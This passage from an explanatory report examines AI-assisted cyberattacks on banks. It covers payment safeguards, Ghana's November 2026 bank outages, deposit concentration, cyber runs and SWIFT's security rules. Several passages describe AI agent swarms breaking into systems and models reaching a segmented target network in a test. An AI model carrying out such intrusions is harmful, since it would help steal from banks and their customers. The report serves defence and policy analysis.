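So the IMF's view is right about the documented attacks but may need revising for the strongest models. The practical advice for most banks in countries with thin capacity is the same for now, because they still have the routine weaknesses, which attackers will use first since they are easier to exploit.

### Which safeguards still hold?

Faster attacks mostly weaken safeguards that depend on a person noticing an intrusion in time. Limits on payments remain more effective, because a thief who takes over a network in five hours instead of five months still has to get the money out.

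A cap on how much money can leave the bank in a day works the same way however fast the attacker is. It has to cover the whole bank as well as each customer. OPERA1ER once moved stolen money through more than 400 accounts, and even if each account were limited to $1,000 a day, 400 of them could send out $400,000. The cap also has to sit on a system the intruders don't control, which in the Cosmos Bank theft meant the card networks' systems. It would also block some genuine large payments, so customers would need a way to get those approved.

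A bank can delay a large payment to a new recipient for a day, and an attacker can't shorten that delay with more computing power. The delay helps only to the extent that someone checks the payment before it ends. Staff in Dhaka first saw the Fed's queries about 40 hours after the first false order, so a 24-hour delay would have ended before anyone looked. A 48-hour delay would have left them eight hours to act, but on a Saturday, when nobody in New York was answering. Delays also take away the speed that makes instant payments attractive, so banks would probably have to reserve them for unusual sums and recipients.

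Requiring two people to approve a payment adds little security if both use passwords on the same network, since an AI agent that searches thoroughly may find both passwords. It adds much more if the second person uses a separate device or calls the customer on a number already on file. Someone also has to compare the payee and amount with the original order, because an employee who approves a hundred payments in an hour is not really checking them.

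Checks at the correspondent bank remain valuable because the intruders have not entered its computers, but AI could weaken them somewhat. An agent that can read a bank's records quickly could prepare false orders that look more like ordinary business than the 35 sent from Bangladesh Bank. But to look ordinary, those orders would have had to name the kind of institution Bangladesh Bank usually paid, and accomplices would have found it much harder to collect the money there.

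AI probably speeds up the cash-out less than any other step. It might help with forged documents and false identities, but thieves still have to arrange accounts in advance, and somebody still has to withdraw the money or move it on.

These payment checks would not keep a bank open during an attack meant to disrupt it. For that, Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and preparing to restore services quickly. They acknowledge that the controls can be costly and difficult to implement. Zero Energy's designers had divided their network into three parts, and the models still reached the target part, though it usually took them many hours and nobody was monitoring the network.

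## What happened to Ghana's banks in November 2026?

Ghana's central bank governor linked attacks on the country's banks to AI agents while services were still disrupted. By 8 December 2026, the public knew when services had failed and how the authorities had responded, but not how the attackers got in, whether they stole anything, or whether they used AI.

### From the first outages to the arrests

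The trouble may have started on Thursday 26 November, as a customer told Radio France Internationale that he had been trying to withdraw cash since that day (report on allAfrica). On Friday 27 November, apps and USSD menus stopped working at Access Bank, GCB Bank, First Atlantic Bank, Fidelity Bank and Stanbic Bank (Graphic Online's *Deposits not compromised* (2026)). Greig called the outages week-long on 30 November, but going by these dates, they had lasted only three or four days by then. At some banks they eventually lasted a week or more.

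GCB and Stanbic told customers they were carrying out system maintenance, and Fidelity blamed a technical problem, according to Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals* (2026). The banks did not mention an attack. At a bankers' dinner on Saturday 28 November, the Bank of Ghana's governor, Johnson Asiama, spoke of "agent swarm" cyberattacks.

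The central bank confirmed on Sunday 29 November that attackers had targeted several sectors, including finance. It temporarily lowered the daily limits on bank accounts and mobile money wallets, and set daily and monthly limits for mobile money agents. Customers who needed to move more could go to a branch, where staff would verify them, and banks had to stay open longer to serve them. It advised customers whose apps or instant transfers weren't working to use cash machines, agents, branches or USSD. Graphic Online had reported two days earlier that USSD had failed at the five banks, but some of them may have restored it by then.

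The New Statesman reported that Asiama also ordered banks and payment companies to install monitoring that could block suspicious transactions, and to report unauthorised transfers to a 24-hour central bank team.

On 30 November President John Mahama ordered a task force to investigate and submit a preliminary report within seven days of being set up. The next day Samuel Nartey George, the minister for communication and digital technology, told Parliament that the authorities knew who was behind the attacks and how, when and where they had happened. He gave no names or details, according to Mensah's *Gov't has identified suspects behind Cyberattacks on banks* (2026).

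George returned to Parliament on Thursday 3 December and announced six arrests. He also said that eight commercial banks had not fully restored their online services, and that nobody had compromised the central bank's systems (Mensah, *Cyber attack*, 2026). Press accounts of the briefing don't give the suspects' names, charges or alleged roles.

The attacks were largely contained by 6 December, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). Mensah's *Mahama to receive cyberattack probe update after seven-day deadline* (2026) reported that the task force's deadline had passed by 7 December and that its members were due to brief the president that day while they finished their work. No findings seem to have become public by 8 December.

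### An outage that was partly deliberate

George said at his 3 December briefing that GhIPSS, the central bank's payment company, had itself suspended all online banking services to contain the attack, according to Ghanaian Times' *6 arrested in connection with cyberattack* (2026). "All" probably means the services that pass through GhIPSS, such as instant transfers between banks, because GhIPSS does not run each bank's own app. Greig also reported that some apps and internet banking services were being taken offline.

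The defenders therefore caused part of the outage, but it is unclear how much, because the reports do not date the suspension. If GhIPSS acted on the Friday, a bank that had not been attacked would have lost its transfers at the same time as one that had been breached, and its customers could not have told the difference. "Maintenance" may have been a fair description at a bank that had taken its app down to fix a flaw, although it left out the reason.

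### Theft or disruption?

Officials have not explained what the attackers were trying to do, but the officials' response suggests they feared theft. Lower payment limits restrict how much money somebody can move out, but they don't help bring an app back.

Two other statements suggest that officials were worried about a connection to payment companies, though neither proves that the attackers came through one. Asiama told an audience in Accra that an attack could move money from financial technology companies to bank accounts or mobile wallets, and then into cryptocurrency, within a single weekend. This account comes from Sun Media (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese outlet that summarised Ghanaian reports, so his wording may have changed in translation. George's ministry told banks to add security measures against compromises that might arise from requests by payment companies and the banks that sponsor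 them.

The central bank said customers' deposits seemed safe, which does not rule out theft of a bank's own money or a payment company's. The agencies did not respond when Greig asked whether anyone had stolen funds. Habib Iddrisu, an opposition whip, told Parliament that "a lot of people lost their money". He gave no figures, and some of these people may have lost access to their money rather than had it stolen. The central bank could settle much of this by publishing the total of unauthorised transfers that institutions reported to it, without naming the institutions.

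### How many banks?

Reports of the attacks give several different numbers of banks. They mostly count different things.

| Number of banks | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Dozens" | Greig, 30 November | Banks that the incidents affected, without a list |
| Four | Greig, 30 November | Banks named as having outages, along with "several others" |
| Five | Graphic Online, 29 November | Banks named as losing apps and USSD on 27 November: the same four and Stanbic |
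| Eight | The minister, 3 December | Commercial banks that had not fully restored online services |

"Dozens" is too high if it means full commercial banks, because Ghana has only 23. *Cybersecurity for inclusive finance*, an article from AFI, a network of financial regulators, confirms that number. "Dozens" could be right if it includes rural banks and savings and loans companies. Greig attributes "dozens" to the central bank, but the passages he quotes from its statement contain no number.

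The minister's figure of eight is firmer, but it counts only the banks that were still working to meet the security requirements for resuming online banking. He told Parliament that all the other commercial banks had resumed it, which implies that most of the 23 had stopped for a time. The GhIPSS suspension would explain that. A bank could be among the eight because attackers had entered it or because its systems were too weak to reconnect safely. It is not public which banks the eight are, or whether they include the five that the press named.

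Most likely, nearly every bank lost some services, at least five had failures that customers noticed immediately, and eight still had problems a week later. These numbers cover service failures, and the number of banks the attackers got into has not been published. Iddrisu complained on 3 December that the minister had not given the number of banks and customers affected, or the cost.

### Did the attackers use AI?

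Most of the public case that AI was used in the attacks goes back to Asiama's remark at the dinner. B&FT's *The banking cyber-attacks* (2026), a feature in a Ghanaian business newspaper, says two words from the governor brought AI into the discussion.

News outlets became more certain that the attackers had used AI as they repeated the claim. The central bank's statement of 29 November, as Graphic Online reported it, did not mention AI. On 30 November GhanaWeb reported that the central bank had identified agent swarm attacks as the cause. The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, noted on 1 December that the central bank had not confirmed the use of AI, but Radio France Internationale reported the same day that it had. By 6 December The New Statesman was also stating as fact that the attackers had used agent swarms, although no new evidence had appeared in the meantime.

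Several newspapers also explained how a swarm works. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026) describes agents that take on different parts of a break-in and share what they find. The description begins "For example" and uses nothing from a Ghanaian bank's records, so it is not evidence that the attackers in Ghana used AI. Sun Media pointed to a real case from elsewhere, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated through a shared message board and broke into an outside company's systems earlier in 2026. That case makes a swarm in Ghana easier to believe but is not evidence of one.

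Outside experts had little more information. Desmond Israel, a cybersecurity practitioner, told The New Statesman that a connection with the AI attack tool Artex could not be ruled out, but the same could be said of almost any recent attack. Richard Kumadoe, another security expert, told Radio France Internationale that the central bank had probably been the main target. Two days later the minister said that the central bank's systems were not compromised. These statements could both be true if an attack on the central bank failed, but Kumadoe gave no evidence for his.

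The New Statesman's writer found automated hacking plausible because several services had failed within 48 hours. This argument was reasonable on 1 December but became much weaker two days later, when the minister disclosed the suspension. One decision at GhIPSS could have stopped services at many banks within minutes. A flaw in software that several banks share, or one stolen password at a company that connects them, could also have caused several failures within a short time.

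Other experts pointed to more ordinary weaknesses. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana limits transactions following digital service disruptions* (2026) cites a cybersecurity expert, Yaw Gyeabour, who warned of outdated software as well as AI. The analyst Selorm Branttie named system vulnerabilities as a potential cause, according to Ghanamma's *System vulnerabilities amid rising AI threats potential cause of cyberattacks on banks* (2026). These explanations are consistent with the use of AI, since an AI agent would look for the same flaws.

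The governor's remark still deserves more weight than a commentator's guess. His central bank runs a shared monitoring centre that covers every commercial bank in the country, so he may have seen records that the public has not. But he was speaking to bankers a day after the outages began, and he may have been describing a type of threat rather than reporting what investigators had found. The central bank also has some reason to favour the AI explanation, because a new kind of attack is less embarrassing for a supervisor than a missed software update.

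No forensic evidence seems to be public. Evidence of AI involvement would include network records showing software working through many systems faster than people could, a copy of the attack tool, or confirmation from an AI company that the attackers used its model. The police may have some of this if they took computers from the six suspects. The minister, who says the authorities know the method, could also describe it in general terms without naming anyone. Until such details are public, AI involvement is plausible but unproven, so other countries should not treat Ghana as a confirmed case of an AI attack on banks.

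### Two hundred thousand attempts in a day

On 3 December Elhanan Owureku Asare, the central bank's head of fintech and innovation, said on television that regulated institutions had reported more than 200,000 attempts to breach their systems in one day. He described a "global tech pandemic" of AI-powered attacks. The New Statesman's headline, *Ghanaian banks report 200,000 daily cyberattack attempts* (2026), changed the one-day count to a daily rate and the regulated institutions to banks.

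Like Angola's count of attempted attacks, the number probably includes many routine automated probes, so it does not show that AI was involved. It also does not show whether any attacks succeeded, because an institution usually counts an attempt when its defences have noticed and blocked it. The count may therefore miss the most important attempts, such as a thief logging in once with a stolen password.

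It is also hard to tell whether 200,000 is unusual, because Asare gave no figure for a normal day. According to Sun Media, the central bank's monitoring centre now covers about 900 institutions. If all of them contributed, the average was about 220 attempts each, slightly fewer than the 250 a day that Angola's central bank alone reported for 2024. The comparison with Angola is rough, because the two countries may define an attempt differently. If the attempts were all aimed at Ghana's 23 commercial banks, the average was about 8,700. The total is hard to interpret without knowing which institutions reported and how many attempts they record on a normal day.

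### The 209.7 million cedis

Ghana's Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,938 incidents and losses of about 209.7 million cedis from January to September 2026. These figures cover all kinds of cybercrime that people and organisations reported to the authority, and most of it probably had nothing to do with breaking into a bank. Several reports of the November attacks included the loss figure, but it excludes those attacks because the period ended almost two months before the first bank's app went down.

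The figure is alarming instead because the average loss per incident rose from about 4,900 cedis to about 42,500. The authority recorded 4,604 incidents and losses of 22.5 million cedis in 2025. Incidents then rose by only 7%, while losses rose more than ninefold. If the 2025 figures cover the whole year, the real increases are larger. A few very large cases or better reporting by big organisations could account for most of the change, but no one can tell unless the authority publishes its largest cases separately.

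The authority's count of fraud is also incomplete. The central bank counted 101 million cedis as at risk from fraud in 2025, more than four times the losses the authority recorded for that year. The two bodies evidently collect different reports. Neither has published a figure for the cost of the November attacks.

### Who should investigate?

The Cyber Security Authority chairs the task force. Its other members include the central bank, GhIPSS, three mobile money companies, the banks' association and the police, according to allAfrica. Ghanaian Times' *President Mahama orders probe into Cyber Attacks on financial institutions* (2026) also lists the telecoms regulator, the Financial Intelligence Centre and the Bureau of National Intelligence. The task force is to establish the causes, methods and impact of the attacks, identify those responsible as far as possible, and find any failures of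 governance, compliance or control that contributed. A full report is to follow the preliminary one.

The opposition in Parliament, known as the Minority, also wants an independent inquiry. Abdul Kabiru Tiah Mahama, one of its members, argued that Parliament should verify the findings itself because disruption on this scale raised concerns about national security and sovereignty. He said businesses had stopped operating and individuals had reported losses. Kojo Oppong Nkrumah called for an immediate security audit across the financial sector and asked whether a criminal network or a hostile foreign power was responsible.

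The government mainly asked for time in reply. George promised to update Parliament when the investigation ended. The member for Sissala East urged the Minority to let the task force establish the facts, according to Ghanamma's *Cyberattacks* (2026).

The Minority's best argument, though it may not have said so, is who sits on the task force. The central bank supervises the banks and owns GhIPSS. The Cyber Security Authority enforces the country's cybersecurity law and had issued several advisories in the eight weeks before the attacks. If banks ignored those advisories, the task force would have to ask its own chair why neither body made them comply. The authority has since warned that institutions that break the law face regulatory action, which puts the blame on them before anyone has published a finding.

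The government also has a good argument that an inquiry without the task force's members would have been slow in the first week, because they hold the records, the switch and the power to arrest. A public hearing could expose flaws that eight banks had not yet fixed, or harm a trial of the six suspects. These are reasons to hold an independent review later and hear some of the evidence in private, rather than to have none. A review is also more useful because the minister claimed on 1 December to know the answers, a day after the president had ordered a task force to find them.

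### What the emergency measures protected, and what they cost

The central bank could use payment limits without knowing how the attackers worked, because the limits reduced how much could leave each account in a day whatever route the attackers had taken. Thieves can get around such a limit by using many accounts, as OPERA1ER did, but the limits on agents make it harder to turn the money into cash. Of these limits, only those on accounts and wallets could slow money going into cryptocurrency.

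Suspending transfers between banks was a stronger measure. It could stop stolen money or false payment requests from moving between banks while staff worked out which ones were affected. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether either measure prevented a theft, because no figures on attempted or blocked transfers are public. The case for both measures therefore has to be that the authorities faced an attack of unknown size at a weekend, when money can move furthest before anyone checks.

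This protection disrupted customers' banking at the end of the month, when wages arrive and bills fall due. The man who spoke to Radio France Internationale, a father who normally pays online, tried a cash machine on Saturday and again on Sunday but got no money. He withdrew a little on a later visit. Queues had grown because the apps were down, and machines had run empty. The central bank had sent customers to those machines, so it should have arranged for banks to refill them more often. According to Iddrisu, some people had still not received their salaries by 3 December.

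Limits are also harder on some customers than on others. A trader in Accra who needs to exceed the limit can walk to a branch that stays open late, but someone in a village may need most of a day for the trip. Ghana had 27.1 million active mobile money accounts in October 2026. Neither of the Graphic Online reports gives the new limits in cedis, so it is hard to judge how many ordinary payments they blocked.

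Oppong Nkrumah told Parliament that mobile money transactions exceeded 4 trillion cedis in 2025, or about 11 billion a day. Delaying 2% of one day's transactions would hold up about 220 million cedis, slightly more than all the cybercrime losses reported for the first nine months of 2026. Most delayed payments eventually go through, so the harm is much smaller than the amount delayed. Still, an emergency measure that delays payments can easily harm the public more than a moderate theft would, so the authorities need to review it daily.

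They seem to have done roughly that, since most commercial banks were back online within a week. Benjamin Madugu Avornyotse of the Cyber Security Authority argued on 7 December that for the eight still offline, "it is better to resolve the issue properly than to rush", though he accepted that long disruptions could damage confidence in the banks. He is probably right about any bank with a known flaw that attackers could use again, because a second outage would do more damage than a few more days of the first. His argument would be more convincing if those banks had told customers when to expect their services back, as the central bank instructed on 29 November.

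Communication was the weakest part of the response, and the easiest to improve. For at least a day, several banks let customers believe that their apps were down for maintenance, which gave those customers little reason to distrust a caller who offered to restore their access in exchange for a PIN. The government then announced a toll-free number for complaints. When members of Parliament tried it in the chamber on 3 December, the minister and one colleague got through, but Iddrisu and the Speaker both heard a recorded message that the number was incorrect. The fault may have depended on which phone network they used, in which case a test call from each network beforehand would have found it.

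## Can an attack on one bank become a national crisis?

Ghana's authorities shut down part of the payment system, so problems at some banks soon affected customers of nearly all banks. The harm an attack could do in another country depends largely on how much of that country's money the affected banks hold and how depositors react.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of deposits or assets held by the three or five largest banks. It doesn't show how evenly those banks split that share. The five largest banks hold 60% of deposits if each has 12%, but also if one has 40% and the other four have 5% each. An outage at one bank can block at most 12% of deposits in the first case and 40% in the second.

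The Herfindahl index squares each bank's percentage market share and adds up the squares, which gives large banks extra weight. A country with a single bank would score 10,000. If Ghana's 23 commercial banks were all the same size, they would score about 435, the lowest score possible with that many banks. Under US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

In a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues find that critical services such as payments are highly concentrated within countries, and that this concentration has been fairly stable since the 2010s. They give the largest banks' market share as a median across countries, which can't show whether Ghana is more exposed than Kenya or Bangladesh. A central bank can calculate both measures for its own country from the balance sheets that banks already file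 with it.

### An invented example

Suppose a country has 10 billion dollars in deposits, divided among five banks with shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8%. Its Herfindahl index is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 144 + 64, or 2,658. The two largest banks keep their accounts on software from the same supplier, and an attack on the supplier stops both banks at once. Customers cannot reach 65% of the country's deposits, or 6.5 billion dollars, although nobody has stolen anything.

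If those customers ask for 5% of the money in cash, the two banks need 325 million dollars but have only 200 million in their vaults. At 3%, they would need 195 million, which they could cover. Whether the cash runs out would therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how worried people are.

The index does not account for the shared supplier. An attack on that supplier could hit both banks at once, as if they were a single bank with 65% of deposits. Counting them as one raises the index from 2,658 to 4,658. A supervisor can make this adjustment only if it knows which banks share suppliers, and few supervisors in these countries have that information.

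The banks may also be unable to hand out the cash they have. A cashier who can't see a customer's balance doesn't know how much to pay, so each branch needs a recent copy of the balances that doesn't depend on the failed software. Customers of the three working banks might also withdraw money as a precaution. If they took out 5% as well, that would be another 175 million dollars.

The central bank could send banknotes from its own vaults, or limit withdrawals, as Ghana did. A limit that cut demand at the two affected banks by two-fifths would reduce it to 195 million, just within the cash they hold.

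These banks are short of cash but not necessarily insolvent, because their borrowers still owe them the same amounts. Banks in poorer countries often have enough capital to absorb sizeable losses. The median capital ratio of 1,415 banks in emerging and developing economies was 18.2% in 2024, according to World Bank figures in The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026). A bank with that ratio could lose a sum equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets to thieves and still have a ratio of about 16%. But capital doesn't restore a failed computer system, and 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, according to the same article.

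### How an outage could cause a run

A cyberattack could cause a bank run even if depositors don't fear that the bank will fail, as they do in an ordinary run. In what economists call a cyber run, companies withdraw their deposits because they need them to make payments every day and an attack could lock them out, even if their money is safe (Duffie and Younger, 2019). A company that must pay wages on Friday may move its money as soon as it hears of trouble on Wednesday.

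Large depositors matter most here because they move large sums quickly. In the United States, the deposits that companies and institutions use for payrolls and other routine payments make up 60% of banks' unsecured wholesale funding (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2022, *Cybersecurity and financial stability*). The share may be quite different in Ghana or Bangladesh.

The danger of a run is greater at banks that are still working, and at the attacked bank on the day it reopens, because customers who are locked out can't withdraw their money. A bank that restores its app on Monday morning should therefore have extra cash in its branches by then, even if the technical problem is fixed.

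An outage can also hurt other banks even without a panic. If a bank can't settle the instant payments its customers have already sent, the recipients' banks have to wait for the money and may struggle to make their own payments. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on any of the five US banks most active in wholesale funding markets would significantly affect other banks. In a country with only a few large banks, the healthy ones could find it harder to cover the shortfall.

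Attackers can make all this worse through timing. Eisenbach (2025), writing for the New York Fed, points out that cyberattacks differ from severe weather because attackers choose the target and the moment. Attackers who wanted to cause a run could wait for the end of the month, or for a week when people were already worried about the currency. A bank that plans for an outage on an average day is therefore underprepared.

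### Runs so far

Barbosa and colleagues found no significant bank run caused by a cyberattack up to April 2024. But when they compared US banks' deposits before and after attacks between 2014 and 2022, they found more gradual withdrawals. About six quarters after an incident, deposits at smaller banks were about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been. The effect across all banks was smaller.

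A 5% fall in deposits over a year and a half hurts a bank's business, but it is much slower than a run. In the invented example, withdrawals would average about 54 million dollars a quarter, and the 200 million in the vaults would easily cover each quarter's total. The US result may not carry over to countries with thin capacity. Americans have deposit insurance and can choose among thousands of banks. Depositors in a country with five banks have fewer places to move their money, so they might leave it where it is or take it home in cash.

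The lack of bank runs after past cyberattacks is reassuring about similar attacks. But Barbosa and colleagues attribute it to the attacks' limited effect on financial transactions, so it is poor evidence of what depositors would do if the largest banks stopped making payments for two weeks.

Lesotho's two-week suspension of payment services in December 2023 was a national payments crisis, but the harm its central bank later described did not include a rush to withdraw deposits. This is only one case, though, and an incomplete test of whether a payments crisis can cause a bank run, because customers could still use their own banks while transfers between banks were down.

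An attack on a company that few customers have heard of can have similar effects. In October 2020, a breach at Pegasus Technologies, which connected Ugandan banks with mobile money services, led Stanbic Bank, MTN and Airtel to suspend transfers between bank accounts and mobile wallets. A customer's bank and phone company could both be working normally while the link between them was down. Someone who is paid into a bank account but buys food with mobile money depends on that link as much as on the bank.

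Bulgaria, by contrast, had a bank run without a break-in. On 27 June 2014, customers withdrew 10% of the retail deposits at First Investment Bank, the country's largest domestic bank, after false rumours that it was short of cash spread by email and social media. If the largest bank in the invented example lost the same share of all its deposits, it would need 400 million dollars, twice what it and its stricken rival together hold in their vaults.

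The Bulgarian case suggests that attackers who want to cause a run may have more success attacking a bank's reputation than its computers. AI makes false messages cheaper to produce in large numbers, and Adrian and colleagues warn that coordinated disinformation could amplify herd behaviour when markets are already under stress. A rumour would be most effective during a real outage, when customers can't check their balances. A bank that describes an attack as maintenance helps such rumours spread, because customers who discover the truth have less reason to believe its next statement.

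### Ogden's argument about small institutions

*(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save* (Ogden, 2026) argues that a country can no longer safely concentrate its few defenders at its largest banks, because attackers threaten smaller institutions too. Nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal account, and providers reached many of them by replacing expensive cash with software. Small lenders also hold accounts at larger institutions, which connects them to the rest of the financial system.

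Ogden argues that the cost of an attack has fallen almost to zero, so even small lenders in rural South Asia should expect one. He thinks the financial inclusion industry has worried too much about scams against individual customers and too little about the danger to whole systems.

FAI's *Financial inclusion's efficiency is now exposure*, a summary of a webinar that Ogden moderated for his research centre, argues that AI lets attackers try thousands of targets at once, so each attempt needs a smaller payoff to be worthwhile.

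Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success and a human expert's time costs 2,000 dollars per attempt. The attacker would spend an average of 200,000 dollars for each success and would need to steal more than that to profit. If an AI agent cost 168 dollars per attempt, the median for a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra in the UK test, that threshold would fall to 16,800 dollars. Many small lenders would then become worth robbing.

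If thieves also have to spend 20,000 dollars on accomplices and accounts to collect the money after each successful break-in, the threshold drops from 220,000 dollars to about 37,000, roughly sixfold instead of twelvefold. A small lender can still make itself unattractive to thieves by limiting how much money can leave in a day, but this would not deter an attacker who wants a ransom or just wants to cause damage.

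The older data are consistent with Ogden's claim that small size used to protect institutions. In a study of nearly 17,000 firms from 2014 to 2022, Barbosa and colleagues found that larger firms were notably more likely to suffer a cyber incident. A firm's yearly chance of an incident also rose from 0.5% to more than 2% when telecommunications infrastructure went from Malawi's level to Spain's. That fits Ogden's view that going digital exposes poorer countries, though some of the difference may come from better reporting in richer ones. The data end before AI agents could carry out much of an attack, so they can't show whether small firms have since lost their protection. OPERA1ER's thefts suggest that the protection was incomplete even before then.

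### Can a small lender bring down a system?

Attacks on small lenders would support Ogden's claim about whole systems only if intruders used one as a route into something larger, or if many small lenders failed at once.

The webinar's speakers worried about chained attacks, in which an intruder uses a weakness in one system to reach the next. In Sub-Saharan Africa, a phone company, a bank and a financial technology company often work together to offer a single loan, and each depends on the others' security measures, which it can't inspect. Rakiya Yusuf, a director at Nigeria's central bank, similarly warned bankers that a weakness at one bank, payment company or supplier could have a "one-fire" effect across the system (Ujah, 2026, *Nigeria*). The central bank now considers cyber risk when deciding whether to approve new financial products.

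Ogden's further claim that every digital account can be the starting point for an attack on a larger institution probably overstates the danger from most accounts. A rural lender's account at a commercial bank lets the lender order payments from its own balance, but shouldn't give anyone access to the bank's core system. The commercial bank can also cap those payments and treat the lender's computers as untrusted. The risk is much higher where the two institutions' systems are closely linked, or where a supplier can log in to both. A supervisor could learn more by listing those connections than by treating every account as equally dangerous.

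The argument about many lenders failing together seems stronger. FinDev Gateway (2026) is also concerned that AI tools could hit more institutions at once, including microfinance and mobile money providers. Ghana's 155 rural banks and savings and loans companies may hold a small share of the country's deposits, but an attack on software that many of them used could leave whole districts without a working lender. The Herfindahl index would barely reflect this, because it measures shares of money rather than numbers of people.

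FAI's summary raises the possibility that the authorities will then rescue larger institutions first and treat lenders to the poor as "too small to protect". One of the webinar's speakers, Andrée Simon of the microfinance group Finca International, said that microfinance institutions were "not even close" to affording basic modern technology, let alone the most advanced defences. She also saw an advantage in their reliance on personal relationships. A loan officer who knows her borrowers can keep a paper record for a week, which a provider with no branches or field staff can't do.

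An attack on Lesotho's central bank had already stopped payments between all the country's banks, so Ogden's essay goes too far in calling the attacks in Ghana the first major attack. It also overstates when it describes the reaction in low- and middle-income countries as practically zero, since Ghana already had a shared monitoring centre and Nigeria had begun to change its rules. Ogden's main point still holds, because neither measure shows that a rural lender could withstand an attack.

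### How likely is a destabilising attack?

Several prominent people now expect something worse than anything described so far. South Africa's central bank governor, Lesetja Kganyago, warned in September 2026 that a major cyberattack could cause the next global financial crisis, but he did not estimate how likely that was (Channel Africa, *SARB Governor warns cyberattacks could trigger next global financial crisis*).

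Attar and Habib (2026) wrote on 13 November, in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, that the hedge fund Bridgewater was investing on the assumption that an "economically destabilizing attack" had a one in three chance of happening within a year. They also gave evidence that attackers were getting faster and busier. The number of flaws exploited before a patch existed had roughly doubled since the release of the first open models with strong hacking ability. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack had fallen from a month to 11 days.

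This is good evidence that banks will face more attacks, but it doesn't show how often an attack would destabilise an economy. Attar and Habib give a probability for a destabilising attack in their summary, but they don't define such an attack or show how they calculated the figure. They mention a wave of damaging attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea, yet treat the destabilising attack as still to come. They write that most attacks still involve a human, though they expect that to change soon.

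It would be a mistake to read Bridgewater's one in three figure as a measured frequency, because an investor can have good reason to prepare for an event without being sure of its exact probability. If protection is cheap and the loss would be enormous, a fund might buy the same protection at one in ten as at one in three. The figure is also hard to test, because even if it is right, there is a two in three chance that no such event will happen within the year.

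Other warnings describe a milder outcome. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's supporters and critics agree that cyber disruption will become a routine part of life. More than 50 people in US government, AI, business and cybersecurity expect more frequent and destructive attacks over the next year and a half, according to InternetUA's *Кібератаки можуть стати постійною загрозою у 2027 році* (2026). In the best case the journalists heard, regular outages would leave people without banking or flights for a day. Many recent outages probably came from companies' own preparations for attacks. The US authorities denied that attacks had caused November's failures at Microsoft, airlines and banks.

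None of these forecasts gives the odds for a particular African or Asian country. Bridgewater's one in three presumably refers to an attack large enough to matter to a global investor, which would exclude two weeks without bank transfers in Lesotho. The chance of a national crisis in any one small country could be far lower than one in three even if the chance of a crisis in at least one of them is higher. To take an invented figure, if 50 countries each had a 2% chance of a crisis in a given year, and the attacks were unrelated, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 64%. The fact that a country has had no crisis so far is therefore weak evidence that its risk is low.

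The forecasts also don't settle how a bank should divide a small budget between preventing attacks and withstanding those that succeed, a trade-off that Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) model in *Cybersecurity and financial stability*. Some ways of preparing to withstand an attack are cheap, even for a bank with little cyber defence capacity. It can keep a separate copy of its balances, agree in advance how to get extra banknotes, and practise paying customers from a printed list. These preparations would be worth making even if the odds were well below one in three, since they also help after a failed software update.

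## Do SWIFT's security rules protect small banks?

Since the theft from Bangladesh Bank, SWIFT has set security rules for every bank on its network to reduce the risk of a false order emptying a bank's dollar account abroad. Known thefts by false SWIFT order have become rare, probably partly because of these rules. But the rules protect only a bank's connection to SWIFT, and the users who fall behind on them tend to be small.

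### What a bank has to do

SWIFT announced its Customer Security Programme in 2016, after the first thefts became public, according to FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*. The programme sets rules, called controls, for the customer's end of the connection, where the thieves had broken in. Swift's *Understand Controls* groups them under three aims. A bank must secure its environment, for example by keeping the computers that handle SWIFT messages apart from the office network and the internet. It must also know and limit who can use those computers, and it must detect odd activity and have a plan for responding.

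Mandatory controls apply to every user, though the list depends on how the user connects to SWIFT. Advisory controls are recommendations that may become mandatory later. The first version had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls, according to KPMG's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme* (2017). The 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte. The total has risen only from 27 to 32, but a small bank that met just the mandatory controls in 2017 may now have to meet over 60% more.

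Every SWIFT user must submit a statement of compliance, called an attestation, between July and December each year. Since mid-2021, an independent assessor has had to support the attestation. The assessor can be an outside firm or the bank's own compliance, risk or internal audit staff. Marianne Demarchi, a SWIFT executive, told Eurofi (2025) that the programme requires "audits at each endpoint", but SWIFT describes the check as an assessment rather than a full audit. An assessment is cheaper and quicker.

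A bank can rely on the previous year's assessment for controls that haven't changed, unless that assessment was itself carried over, according to *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* by BDO, a firm that carries out these assessments. Some controls can therefore go two years without a fresh check.

### What other banks and supervisors can see

Any SWIFT user can see whether another has a valid attestation, but must ask the owner for its contents, including the level of compliance, and the owner can refuse (Swift). Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* explains that SWIFT can report users who have no valid attestation, breach the mandatory controls or skip the independent assessment, and that supervisors can look up these failures in real time. But BDO notes that SWIFT does not disconnect a bank for admitting non-compliance.

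The penalty therefore depends on the supervisor's response, and many supervisors have not responded. The National Bank of Belgium leads the group of central banks that oversee SWIFT. The 2023 and 2024 editions of its *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* both reported that supervisors' use of the data had fallen short of expectations. SWIFT had trouble even identifying the right authority in countries that have several. A central bank with two examiners loses a lot by ignoring the data, because it could use the list of banks with known gaps to decide which ones to visit first.

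### Catching a false payment

SWIFT also offers tools for catching false orders that get past a bank's defences. One is a daily report of the bank's messages, sent over a separate channel. Bangladesh Bank had no such independent record in 2016. SWIFT's *Three years on from Bangladesh* (2019) found that in the vast majority of cases SWIFT investigated, the false orders would have been missing from the bank's own payment software, so comparing the software's records with the daily report would have exposed them.

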